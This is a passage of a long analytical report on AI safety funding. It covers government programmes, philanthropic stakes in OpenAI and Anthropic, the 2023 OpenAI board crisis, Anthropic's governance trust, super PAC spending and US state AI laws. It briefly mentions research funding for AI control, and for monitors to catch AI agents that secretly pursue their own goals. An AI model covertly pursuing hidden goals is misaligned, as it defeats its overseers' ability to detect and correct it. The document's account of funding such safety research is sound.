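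In 2023 the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, started a $20 million programme called Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. It funded research on ways to show that systems which learn from data will behave safely, including in situations their designers didn't foresee. Coefficient supplied part of the money, so this programme's budget too overlaps with the grants philanthropists report.

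The NSF and DARPA, the American military's research agency, jointly run a newer programme called AI Forge, in collaboration with CAISI. It covers interpretability (working out why a model produces a given output), AI control, and robustness against inputs designed to make a model fail. The Department of War, the Trump administration's name for the defence department, describes it as a $40 million programme but doesn't say what period that covers.

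Coefficient funds work on much the same subjects at Redwood and elsewhere, but DARPA's motive is different. DARPA's *AI Forge report* (2026) says the programme should ensure that "American AI dominance" rests on systems that are as secure and reliable as they are capable. DARPA expects the research to help companies and federal agencies adopt AI faster, so success on its terms could mean more haste. The research can still be useful for safety, because a good control method works regardless of why it was funded.

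AI Forge has barely started. GovSignals' *About AI Forge*, the web page of its research forum, listed 129 participating institutions but no open challenges, active projects or published results. AI Forge would pair universities with frontier developers, because academics can rarely afford to work on the largest models. Ellen Zegura, who runs the NSF's computer science directorate, expects the agency to be unable to pay for the most powerful computing, according to FedScoop's *NSF’s AI agenda*. The NSF also lost more than 500 workers in 2025. DARPA drew up AI Forge's research problems at a workshop with eight frontier developers, so the developers help to decide which problems the public money addresses.

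American spending on capability is far larger. The government has pledged $5 billion to boost AI in scientific research (Kovac, 2026), which is 125 times the figure for AI Forge. *U.S. Spy Agencies Experience $9 Billion AI Chip Reality Check* describes another $9 billion for data centres where the intelligence agencies can run advanced AI. The CHIPS and Science Act of 2022 provided $39 billion in subsidies for chip factories, though many of the chips they make go into cars and phones.

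Defence budgets show a similar pattern, but AI spending is hard to separate from the rest. One law, reproduced by the legal database ETO AGORA, provides $1.1 billion to expand the small-drone industry and $400 million for command-and-control tools, both available until September 2029. Not every drone uses much AI, but if even a tenth of the drone money paid for AI, that would be $110 million, nearly three times the figure for AI Forge.

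### Canada, the EU and Asia

Canada's 2024 budget set aside C$50 million for a new AI safety institute over five years from 2024–25, and C$2 billion, 40 times as much, for computing for Canadian researchers and companies over the same period. The institute spends some of its money abroad, for instance through the Alignment Project.

In 2024 Singapore turned its Digital Trust Centre, a university research centre set up in 2022 with S$50 million, into its AI safety institute. That year the government also promised more than S$1 billion over five years for computing, skills and the AI industry. Japan's institute, also set up in 2024, mainly writes guidance on testing AI systems and looking for flaws in them. Later that year the Japanese government announced at least ¥10 trillion of support for chips and AI up to the 2030 fiscal year. This includes loans and guarantees, so the direct cost is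 lower.

The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models under the EU's AI Act and serves as a centre of expertise. In 2025 it offered contracts worth about €9 million for outside help in assessing the most serious risks from such models. That year the Commission also announced a €20 billion fund for very large AI computing centres, which it hopes to finance partly with private money.

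Less is known about China's public spending on AI safety. In 2025 several Chinese universities, laboratories and state-linked research bodies formed the China AI Safety and Development Association, which represents the country in discussions with foreign safety institutes. It is a network of existing organisations, and outsiders can't tell how much public money goes to its safety work. Spending on capability is easier to see, and in 2024 the state set up the third phase of its national chip fund with 344 billion yuan, about $47 billion. Because so little is disclosed about safety spending, comparing the two is a poor guide to China's priorities.

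### What could change a developer's incentives

A voluntary test saves a developer money, but the saving is small for a company with billions of dollars to spend, and time matters more. The test need not delay a release if AISI runs it while the developer is still doing its own checks. But if AISI needs another month, a developer that waits gives its rivals a month's advantage, and rivals that never agreed to the test face no such delay.

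The information can still influence a developer, because its staff may not have known about a flaw or may have lacked the evidence to persuade their managers to fix it. But companies that expect to do badly have the strongest reason not to take part, and AISI can neither compel them nor stop a release.

Developers that don't take part in testing can still use published research, though no developer has to. The companies that help fund the Alignment Project may be more willing than others to try its results.

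The EU's AI Office has the clearest means of changing the incentives. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand information, have a model evaluated, and fine its provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual sales of $50 billion, the largest fine would be $1.5 billion, which might be less than it expects to gain by releasing a model several months before its rivals. The Commission can also restrict a model or order it off the European market, which may deter a company with many European customers more than the fine would.

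Governments could get some of the same effect by buying only from developers that submit to independent tests. Britain has the beginnings of a market for such tests, but techUK says the government's plan for trusted outside assessors has no dedicated funding. Narayan has also suggested that Britain could use its experience in chip design to develop ways of verifying what AI systems are doing. This is the public proposal closest to an agreement that rivals can check, but the October package had no item for it.

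### Help from the companies being tested

OpenAI and Anthropic have promised the new British biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models. That maximum is twice what the government is paying for the laboratory. The credits are probably worth less than £200 million, both because that is the upper limit and because a credit is worth its face value only if the laboratory would otherwise have bought the same amount of use. Providing the credits also costs the companies less than the retail price.

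Nvidia's gift of computing to British researchers is worth $50 million (about £37 million) a year, more than half of AISI's annual budget before the October increase. Nvidia says most of it will go to Britain's wider AI safety and security research community, and some to university groups in Oxford and London. Nvidia sells chips to most of the developers whose models AISI mainly tests and profits when they build faster, though it isn't one of those developers.

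A government may hesitate to criticise or regulate companies that support its research, even if their gifts come without conditions. A minister who has just announced a laboratory that runs on a company's models would find it awkward to call the next model unsafe. Staff also move between government and AI companies. Matt Clifford, who welcomed the laboratory on Anthropic's behalf, used to be the prime minister's AI adviser. Astralis can turn down AI companies' money, but a public laboratory that studies what AI can do to biology could hardly avoid using their products.

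This concern has reasonable answers. The credits go to the biosecurity laboratory and Nvidia's computing goes to researchers across the country, while AISI's own £360 million comes from taxpayers. Companies do contribute directly to AISI's Alignment Project, but outside experts and a moderation board assess the proposals. OpenAI and Anthropic are also rivals, so neither would want the government to favour the other.

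The replies are weaker on access, because AISI can't examine an unreleased model unless the developer hands it over, however large its budget. Depending on developers' goodwill gives it a reason to avoid offending them. A legal right to test would remove that reason for models sold in Britain. Until then, the best evidence of AISI's independence would be a record of publishing results that the companies didn't like.

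## Investment records: safety-minded stakes in AI developers

A large donor or investor can make a board seat or a vote a condition of the money, while a testing institute has to ask a developer for access. People worried about AI risk backed OpenAI from 2015 and Anthropic from 2021, partly hoping for such influence. Their money helped create two strong competitors, but the control that came with it proved weak the one time anyone openly tested it.

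### OpenAI as a counterweight to Google

By 2015 Google owned DeepMind, then the leading AI laboratory. Sam Altman, who ran the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, wrote to Elon Musk that nobody could stop the development of AI, so it would be better if someone other than Google developed it first. That December they and several colleagues launched OpenAI as a non-profit with no shareholders. Its backers, including Musk and the investor Peter Thiel, pledged $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had received about $130 million in donations, including less than $45 million from Musk.

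OpenAI's founders hoped that spreading AI widely would prevent any one company from controlling it. Open Philanthropy shared their fears, but recalled in *OpenAI general support* (2017) that it had disagreed with this emphasis because some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse or accidents.

OpenAI's donors received no shares, and the non-profit's board had control. Musk left the board in 2018 after a dispute over who would run OpenAI. A year later OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money, and Microsoft put in $1 billion. The attorneys general of California and Delaware approved a further restructuring in October 2025. The restructuring left the non-profit with 26% of the business, though most of the value of that stake exists only on paper, according to Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge*.

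OpenAI succeeded as a counterweight, since Google has no monopoly on advanced AI. But a laboratory far ahead of its competitors has little reason to hurry, and OpenAI gave Google a serious competitor. Nobody knows whether Google would have used a longer lead to be careful. Other companies, such as Facebook and Baidu, were also hiring AI researchers and might have caught up.

### A $30 million seat on the board

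In March 2017 Open Philanthropy recommended granting OpenAI $10 million a year for three years. OpenAI had asked about funding for safety research, and Open Philanthropy proposed a partnership instead. Open Philanthropy's executive director, Holden Karnofsky, would join OpenAI's board and, with one other director, oversee OpenAI's work on safety and governance. He planned to visit about once a week.

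Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the research the grant would pay for. It thought that if AI transformed the world within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that only studied the risks. It also hoped that close ties with a leading laboratory would make safety research more respectable and help Open Philanthropy form relationships with top researchers.

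Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, suspected that Open Philanthropy and OpenAI were really exchanging endorsements. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined. Yet he thought the sum meant little to OpenAI, and inferred that OpenAI wanted the approval of a funder known for caring about safety. OpenAI's later accounts weaken that argument. If the $130 million in donations includes the grant, Open Philanthropy supplied nearly a quarter of the total. In that case the money was useful to OpenAI, and it is harder to dismiss the concern that the grant contributed to the race.

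Defenders of the grant reply that OpenAI already existed and would have found money elsewhere, probably from investors before 2019. If so, the grant may have delayed its commercial turn. This is plausible but hard to check. Without the grant, OpenAI might also have run short of cash and accepted worse terms or cancelled an expensive experiment, either of which could have slowed it down.

Open Philanthropy planned to ask each year whether the partnership had made a concrete difference to what OpenAI did. No public account shows whether it did, partly because directors must keep board business confidential. Karnofsky was on the board when OpenAI created its for-profit company. He left in 2021, after his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic. Open Philanthropy had valued the seat highly but no longer held it when ChatGPT was released.

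### The board crisis of November 2023

OpenAI's non-profit board could still dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. On 17 November 2023 four of its six directors voted to remove him, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Two of the four, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, had ties to effective altruism, and Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy.

Microsoft had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI and supplied its computing. It offered jobs to Altman and any colleagues who followed him, and more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft. Many also had money at stake, because investors were about to buy staff shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Within five days Altman had his job back, and Toner and McCauley had agreed to leave the board.

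The episode is good evidence that legal power over a company isn't enough to control it. The directors could dismiss Altman, but they couldn't run OpenAI without its staff and its main supplier of computing. The episode is much weaker evidence about disputes over safety, because a law firm that reviewed the events for OpenAI's new board blamed a breakdown in trust and ruled out concerns about product safety or the pace of development. Toner has said that Altman misinformed the board about safety processes, however, so the breakdown in trust may have been partly about safety. The directors also explained very little in public at the time, and they might have won if they had made a better case to the staff.

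### Anthropic's first investors

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021. Jaan Tallinn led the company's $124 million funding round that May. Dustin Moskovitz also invested, as did the Center for Emerging Risk Research, which is now called Macroscopic and is one of the 13 funders in Manifund's table. Cari Tuna told Forbes India that she and Moskovitz had backed both OpenAI and Anthropic before it was obvious that such companies would make money.

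In April 2022, Anthropic announced a much larger round of $580 million, led by Sam Bankman-Fried of FTX. FTX supplied about $500 million, roughly 70% of what Anthropic raised in the two rounds together. Bankman-Fried was then a prominent effective altruist and said he was worried about AI risk.

These investors gained little formal control. Dario Amodei has said that Anthropic gave FTX non-voting shares and kept Bankman-Fried off the board. But Luke Muehlhauser, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, sat on the board until 2024. Later investors soon put in far more money than the early ones. Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026, according to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), so the first two rounds amount to about 0.5% of the total.

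The financial outcome was much better. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* puts FTX's stake at roughly 8% and its sale price in 2024 at $884 million, but that figure covers only the first of two sales. The second brought in about $450 million. The proceeds went to the bankrupt exchange's creditors. Moskovitz and Tuna had moved their stake into a non-profit vehicle so that any large gain would go to philanthropy, and in November 2025 it was worth an estimated $500 million. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* gives Anthropic's valuation in February 2026 as $380 billion, and KQED's *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* gives $1.5 trillion for November. If the stake grew in proportion and none of it was sold, it would now be worth about $2 billion, before accounting for dilution by new investors.

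### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic's founders tried to build controls into the company's structure. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a type of company whose directors may weigh the public interest against profit. But Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the law doesn't make those directors answerable to the public. Anthropic therefore created a trust in 2023 with five trustees who have no financial stake in the company.

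Nobody paid for this control directly. Shareholders bear its cost, since they have less say over the company and their shares may sell for less. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested that the company's public-benefit status could lead some investors to discount the stock. At a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a 1% discount would be $15 billion.

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before its listing, gives the trust the power to elect and remove a majority of the board. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) counted seven board seats in early October 2026, four of them for the trust to fill. One of those four was vacant, leaving the trust's choices with three of the six occupied seats, short of a majority. The chief executive had the deciding vote in a tie.

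Under new rules that came with the listing, Anthropic's seven co-founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, including the election of directors whom the trust doesn't choose. The trust chooses three directors and other shareholders choose three, according to HeadTopics' *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*. The trust also nominates the seventh, but needs the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are expected to control. If this account is right, the trust can count on only three of the seven board votes.

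The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) reports that Anthropic is using a Nasdaq exemption to put Daniela Amodei, one of its founders, on its nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on that committee but exempts companies controlled by a single shareholder, and Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. The trust's formal power therefore allows a founder to help decide who gets the seat that would give the trust a majority.

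The trust also cannot directly dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* notes, and would have to act through the directors. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. That would give employees a formal way to apply the kind of pressure OpenAI's staff applied in 2023. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Its chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, comes from global health, and Anthropic has appointed Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve. However, the trust chose both members of the board's safety and risk committee.

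The trust is not publicly known to have stopped anything that Anthropic's managers wanted to do. The trustees and managers may never have disagreed about anything important, or the trustees may have got their way in private. The agreement that governs the trust isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how easily others could change or dissolve the trust.

### Did the money feed the race?

Critics see a pattern in which each new company presents itself as the safer choice, then competes with the others for the same researchers, chips and investors. OpenAI's founders distrusted Google, and Anthropic's founders had lost confidence in OpenAI. Musk started xAI in 2023, and Ilya Sutskever, another OpenAI founder, started Safe Superintelligence in 2024. Tallinn, who had also invested early in DeepMind, said in 2023 that a safety-focused company was good to have but that creating Anthropic was also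 a form of proliferation.

The release of ChatGPT in November 2022 may be the best evidence for the charge. The Atlantic reported a year later that OpenAI's leaders had rushed the release partly because they had heard that Anthropic was building a chatbot. Anthropic had trained one in spring 2022, and says it chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. If both accounts are right, Anthropic showed restraint, but news of its chatbot still contributed to OpenAI's rush.

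Defenders argue that somebody was going to build advanced AI anyway, and that a careful developer at the frontier can show rivals what good practice looks like. Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year. Such a developer can also tell lawmakers from experience what a precaution costs, which makes it harder for others to call a proposed rule unworkable. Its researchers can study the most capable models, whereas academics often have to use weaker ones.

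This defence depends on the developer staying careful even when caution hurts its business. Anthropic has since loosened its pledge to pause if its safeguards fall short. Mowshowitz takes its filing to mean that it will accept outside evaluators whether or not its rivals do, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does too. He also says that using AI to improve AI is the core of Anthropic's business plan, and that the company expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. Founders who care about safety still speed up the race when they fear falling behind, much as other founders do.

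Several kinds of evidence could help decide between the charge and the defence. One is a list of the investors Anthropic turned away in 2021 and 2022. If ordinary venture capitalists had offered the same sums, safety-minded money replaced theirs and probably added little speed. Rivals' internal messages could show whether they changed budgets or release dates because of Anthropic, and lawsuits have already made some of OpenAI's early emails public. It would also help to know whether competitors copied any precaution that reduced their sales or slowed them down, and whether they had planned it before Anthropic acted.

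On present evidence, the charge that this funding sped up the race is strongest for OpenAI's founding donations, without which the laboratory might never have opened, and for FTX's $500 million investment in Anthropic, which few investors would have risked on a year-old company with no product. It is weaker for Moskovitz's share of Anthropic's $124 million round, which other wealthy people also joined. Anthropic's defenders could still be right that it improved the industry's habits, because a company can improve its rivals' safety practices while also making them hurry.

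### Smaller bets, shareholder votes and a shared fund

Some investors now avoid frontier developers and back companies that sell safety tools or services. Halcyon Futures invests up to $5 million at a time and occasionally much more. According to Manifund, Halcyon has launched 30 organisations and companies, which have raised $500 million from later funders. Macroscopic also makes for-profit investments. Geoff Ralston, a former president of Y Combinator, opened a fund in 2025 that invests $100,000 in each start-up.

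A company that sells a monitoring tool to every developer has no reason to want one of them to win the race. But it earns more when its customers deploy more AI, and a tool that makes AI agents reliable may persuade businesses to adopt them sooner. Investors in such companies may therefore reduce the danger of each deployment without slowing any developer down.

Shareholders in large technology companies have instead proposed resolutions at annual meetings. In December 2023 the investment firm Arjuna Capital asked Microsoft to report on the risks of AI-generated misinformation, and its proposal won about 21% of the vote. Two months later a proposal by the American trade union federation AFL-CIO, asking Apple to disclose how it used AI and what ethical guidelines it followed, won about 37%. Norway's sovereign wealth fund has said that it expects boards to take responsibility for AI risks.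 In these efforts, shareholders sought disclosure and oversight and did not ask any company to slow down.

Large funds may have more reason to ask AI developers for precautions than their actions so far reflect. A pension fund that owns shares in Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon gains little when one of them takes business from another, but an AI disaster could damage its whole portfolio. It would benefit if all three took the same precautions. But competition law limits what rivals can agree, and founders hold most of the votes at Alphabet and Meta. At Anthropic, the founders' 50.1% of the vote also applies to shareholder proposals, so a resolution they oppose can't win more than 49.9%.

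In late 2023, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI set up a small joint fund, the AI Safety Fund, with philanthropists including Tallinn. It had a little over $10 million. Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* describes 11 projects that shared more than $5 million, chosen from over 100 proposals. The projects included monitors to catch AI agents that secretly pursue their own goals, and tests of whether AI helps people carry out biological or cyber attacks.

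The organisation that ran the fund announced in June 2025 that it was closing, and the Frontier Model Forum, the companies' industry body, took over the fund. The Forum said the remaining money would go to narrow projects on urgent problems. Manifund found no new grantees in 2026 and thinks the fund is winding down. The companies aren't necessarily giving less, since OpenAI's £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) for the British Alignment Project is well over half the size of the whole fund. But neither sum is large enough to show that a developer would accept a real disadvantage for safety.

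### Funders' conflicts of interest

Observer's *How A.I.'s Most Powerful Backers Are Preparing for Its Consequences* (2026) describes founders and investors who speed up AI while spending billions to manage its effects. Some of the conflicts of interest are financial and others are personal. When Open Philanthropy made its grant to OpenAI in 2017, OpenAI researchers Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano were also technical advisers to Open Philanthropy. Both shared a house with Karnofsky, who was engaged to Daniela Amodei. Open Philanthropy disclosed these ties when it announced the grant.

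Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, according to Transformer, which covers these ties and discloses that its own main funder is Coefficient. Close relationships gave Open Philanthropy early knowledge of a field that few other donors understood, but they also make it hard for outsiders to tell whether a decision came from good judgement or loyalty.

Coefficient Giving requires its staff to disclose any gift worth more than $50 that they can't politely refuse, and to get approval before taking payment from anyone outside the organization. These rules work well for gifts and consulting fees, but they do less to address the conflict of interest of a grantmaker who hopes to work for an AI developer one day.

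In October 2026 Coefficient dealt with the financial conflict more directly. It plans to invest in for-profit companies working on AI and biosecurity, and expects to invest hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. By default it will immediately donate the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which buys bed nets. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) explains that the aim is to keep Coefficient's work on AI policy credibly independent. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, would then profit from a rule that helped one of those companies.

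The policy leaves some gaps. Coefficient has supported the malaria charity for 15 years, so if the shares did well, it could give the charity less of its own money and spend the savings elsewhere. The policy covers new investments by Coefficient, not Moskovitz's older stake in Anthropic. Smith calls Coefficient a favourite of Anthropic executives, so the conflict could return if they became donors.

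Independence also reduces an investor's influence, because giving away shares means losing any votes attached to them. In 2017 Open Philanthropy used its money to gain influence within a developer, but under its new name it now prefers to stay independent. It can still set conditions before it invests, though it will have less power to enforce them afterwards.

### Safety giving and capital spending

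These sums are tiny compared with what technology companies spend on building AI. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count after their first-quarter results. That rate of spending would equal the entire AI Safety Fund roughly every seven minutes. Philanthropists were expected to give $1.85 billion to AI safety that year, about 0.26% of the four companies' planned spending.

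The ratio changes a good deal with what one counts.

| Philanthropic money | Capital spending | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| All expected giving, $1.85bn | All planned spending, $725bn | 0.26% |
| All expected giving, $1.85bn | Half the planned spending, $363bn | 0.51% |
| Cautious estimate of giving, $1.44bn | All planned spending, $725bn | 0.20% |
| Generous estimate of giving to ease the race, $0.19bn | All planned spending, $725bn | 0.03% |

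In some ways 0.26% overstates the imbalance. The $725 billion also pays for warehouses and for data centres that run ordinary websites. The second row shows the ratio if only half of it were for AI. A data centre lasts for years, whereas a grant usually pays for a year or two of work. The philanthropic figure leaves out spending by government institutes and the developers' own safety teams. Research is cheaper than construction, and one good method can protect every data centre, so safety spending doesn't need to match capital spending.

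In other ways the figure makes the imbalance look too small. Some of the $1.85 billion is only hoped for, and most of the rest has little to do with easing competition. The capital spending total covers only four companies, so it omits Chinese developers and most of what OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI spend. It also leaves out what the four companies pay their researchers. Amazon and Alphabet raised their spending plans again in the summer. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's computing commitments alone at roughly $800 billion. However, these run for many years and partly overlap with the capital spending, because Anthropic rents computers from some of the four companies.

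### What a stock market listing does to the pressure

A listed company has to publish its results every quarter, and investors can sell its shares as soon as it seems to fall behind. Anthropic faced a similar reaction even before it listed in November 2026. Its third-quarter revenue reached $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, but Mowshowitz considered that disappointing, and prediction markets lowered Anthropic's expected value by about 4%. He blamed a period when its models had been less useful relative to those of OpenAI and others. A listing adds to competitive pressure because the losses from a delay become visible at once and include a fall in the share price as well as lost sales.

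Anthropic warns investors that its mission could lead it to delay or abandon opportunities even if the share price suffers, NDTV Profit reports. Ordinary shareholders can't outvote the founders or replace the trust's directors. Anthropic had $131 billion on hand before the listing, so it could afford a slow year if its leaders wanted one.

But investors can push a company to hurry even without votes. Employees own shares and compare their value with what a rival would offer them. A falling share price makes it harder to keep good researchers or raise the next round of money. The company also has to pay for computing whether or not a model is ready. At the third quarter's pace, Anthropic would earn about $67 billion a year, slightly less than the $69.8 billion in purchases and leases it had to pay for within 12 months. During a long pause, it would be paying for machines that brought in less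 money than planned.

Outsiders also learn more about a developer when it lists its shares. Before the filing, the public knew little about who could overrule the trust or how much computing Anthropic had promised to buy. Listed companies must disclose serious risks and can be sued for misleading investors, so a developer has a reason to report a dangerous flaw it might once have kept quiet. The same rules could also make managers more guarded. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down both the danger of AI and how much Anthropic would sacrifice for safety, perhaps to make Anthropic sound like a normal company.

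## Case histories: paying for rules, talks and inspections

A developer that slows down alone falls behind, even if its founders firmly control the votes. Some funders have therefore paid for measures that could affect several rivals at once, such as laws, talks between experts, and inspections. The clearest results so far are state laws that require developers to publish and follow safety policies. The talks have produced joint statements, and a prize for inspections between rival developers was still open in November 2026.

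### Policy staff in Washington, London and Brussels

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy granted $55 million over five years to start the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Some of its researchers studied China's dependence on foreign chip-making machines and argued for restricting their export. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the machines that make them. Tarun Chhabra, who had worked at CSET, was then running technology policy at the National Security Council.

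Few grants can be linked so directly to a major policy, but this policy may have made the race between states worse. A longer American lead could leave more time for testing, but the policy also gives China a reason to build up its own chip industry and expect hostility. The US government might have acted without CSET, since the first Trump administration had already restricted sales to Huawei and pressed the Netherlands not to sell China its most advanced chip-making machines.

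CSET's founding director, Jason Matheny, took over RAND in 2022, and Open Philanthropy gave RAND more than $15 million the next year. Politico reported in December 2023 that RAND had helped shape President Biden's executive order on AI. The order required developers to tell the government about very large training runs and the results of their safety tests. It applied to all American frontier developers, so none could gain an advantage by withholding this information. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

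Politico had started a bigger argument that October with a report on the Horizon Institute for Public Service. Horizon, which Open Philanthropy helped to fund, pays fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said the fellows shifted Congress's attention from present harms, such as biased software, to speculative catastrophes. They also suspected that the licensing rules some people in this network favoured would protect the leading developers, one of which had close personal ties to Open Philanthropy.

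Horizon replied that it picks fellows for their expertise and doesn't tell them what to work on or what to think. Its defenders added that scientific societies have paid for congressional fellows since the 1970s because Congress has few technical staff. Both sides may have overestimated the programme's influence. Congress never passed a licensing law, which weakens both the claim that the fellows had captured it and the claim that the grants eased the race.

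In London, the money mostly affected who was available to hire. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group that began in Oxford with effective altruist support, trained people who later worked for governments and AI developers. Jade Leung helped to found it, worked at OpenAI, and became chief technology officer of Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had to hire quickly in 2023 and probably benefited from having such people available.

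The Brussels case is more promising because the result binds everyone who sells AI in Europe. The European Commission's first draft of the AI Act, in 2021, did not address general-purpose models. The Future of Life Institute was among the groups that pressed for their inclusion, and the final Act covers them. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, expected the EU's AI Office to become the first regulator with binding powers over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. The advocates can claim to have raised the issue early, but it is harder to say that the Act would have left out general-purpose models without them, because ChatGPT appeared during the negotiations and legislators could hardly have ignored it.

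### Election money

In August 2025, AI investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a network of super PACs. A super PAC is a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Leading the Future wants light regulation and one set of national rules to override state laws. Its spokesman told the Los Angeles Times that national rules should support American jobs and help the country win the race against China (*Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates*, 2026).

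Two former members of Congress founded Public First Action a few months later to counter it, according to CNA's *Anthropic to donate $20 million to US political group*. The group campaigns for stricter safeguards and supports its own super PACs.

| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Prominent donors | Marc Andreessen, Ben Horowitz, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Anthropic (not for elections), its chief executive Dario Amodei |
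| Spending on the 2026 midterms | At least $54m | More than $63m, by its own count |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | More than $8m against him | About $15m for him |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Most of these figures come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) cites a tracker that counted only $79 million across 68 congressional seats. The tracker leaves out contests such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million, but that explains little of the difference.

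In *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, Sledge (2026) found from federal records that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries, 42% of it on the primary of Bores, a New York legislator who had co-written the state's AI safety law. He lost in June to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future had punished Bores for the law without clearly gaining a vote against such laws.

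Leading the Future may have lost more from a backlash than it spent on beating Bores. Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reported on 30 June that $20 million of the $80 million had arrived in the previous ten days, which the organisers attributed to anger at attacks on candidates like Bores. Brockman dropped a planned second donation of $25 million after protests from OpenAI's employees.

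Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February and another $20 million in July. In its July announcement, Anthropic (2026) said that neither gift could be used to influence an election. This restriction limits the gifts' direct effect on elections, but a group that has $40 million for education and policy work can put more of its other donations into campaigns.

Some of the policies Anthropic wants would ease competition between companies. It calls for mandatory testing, independent evaluation, civil penalties, and a way for governments to slow or block a dangerous model. If the same rules delayed OpenAI and Google, Anthropic would lose less by being careful. In the announcement, Anthropic also calls for tighter export controls on chips to preserve the American lead, so its donation also supports measures that could intensify the race with China.

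PYMNTS's *Anthropic Gives $40 Million to AI Regulation Group* (2026) reports that critics accuse the company of wanting regulation that will hinder its competitors. Anthropic says its concern about safety is sincere. Both could be true, because a company that already runs expensive tests loses little when the law requires them, while a rival that has skipped them has to catch up. The accusation would be weaker if Anthropic also lobbied for a rule that would hurt its own business, such as one that allowed its models to be blocked.

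The election results are weak evidence of what the money achieved. Leading the Future had an 85% success rate, but its general election spending went mostly to safe seats. By late October, only 5% of the two networks' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. The candidate Leading the Future spent most on in a competitive race, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina, lost. Public First helped to elect Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law. But candidates had reasons to favour regulation regardless of who paid for the advertisements. Two-thirds of voters told an NBC exit poll that AI would do more harm than good, and *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) emphasises anger about data centres.

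Donors also don't always get the policies they hoped for. Byron Donalds won in Florida with Leading the Future's help but came out in favour of state AI regulation anyway. Opponents of regulation have an easier task, though, because blocking a federal law takes far fewer allies than passing one. A bill has to pass both chambers and avoid a veto, and most need 60 votes in the Senate.

### State laws in California, New York and Illinois

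With Congress deadlocked, advocates of safety rules turned to the states. Wiener's first bill, SB 1047 of 2024, would have required developers of the largest models to take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes and to be able to shut those models down. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that had received millions of dollars from Open Philanthropy, co-sponsored the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen's investment firm opposed it. Wiener dropped a proposed new regulator and criminal penalties to win support, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models.

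SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, requires much less. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers. Legislators removed a plan for outside audits before the final vote. Anthropic and Encode endorsed the bill. Encode is a youth-led advocacy group that has received money from the Omidyar Network, a foundation with no special focus on catastrophic risks.

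New York went through much the same process. Its legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December after legislators agreed to drop the ban, cut the largest fine from $30 million to $3 million, and bring the text closer to California's. The law kept a provision that California lacks, an office in the Department of Financial Services to assess frontier models and carry out the Act, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Wrapping up 2025*.

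In spring 2026 OpenAI supported an Illinois bill to protect AI developers from liability for catastrophes they hadn't caused intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published safety reports. Anthropic opposed it. This protection would reduce a company's own losses from a disaster, and therefore its incentive to be careful.

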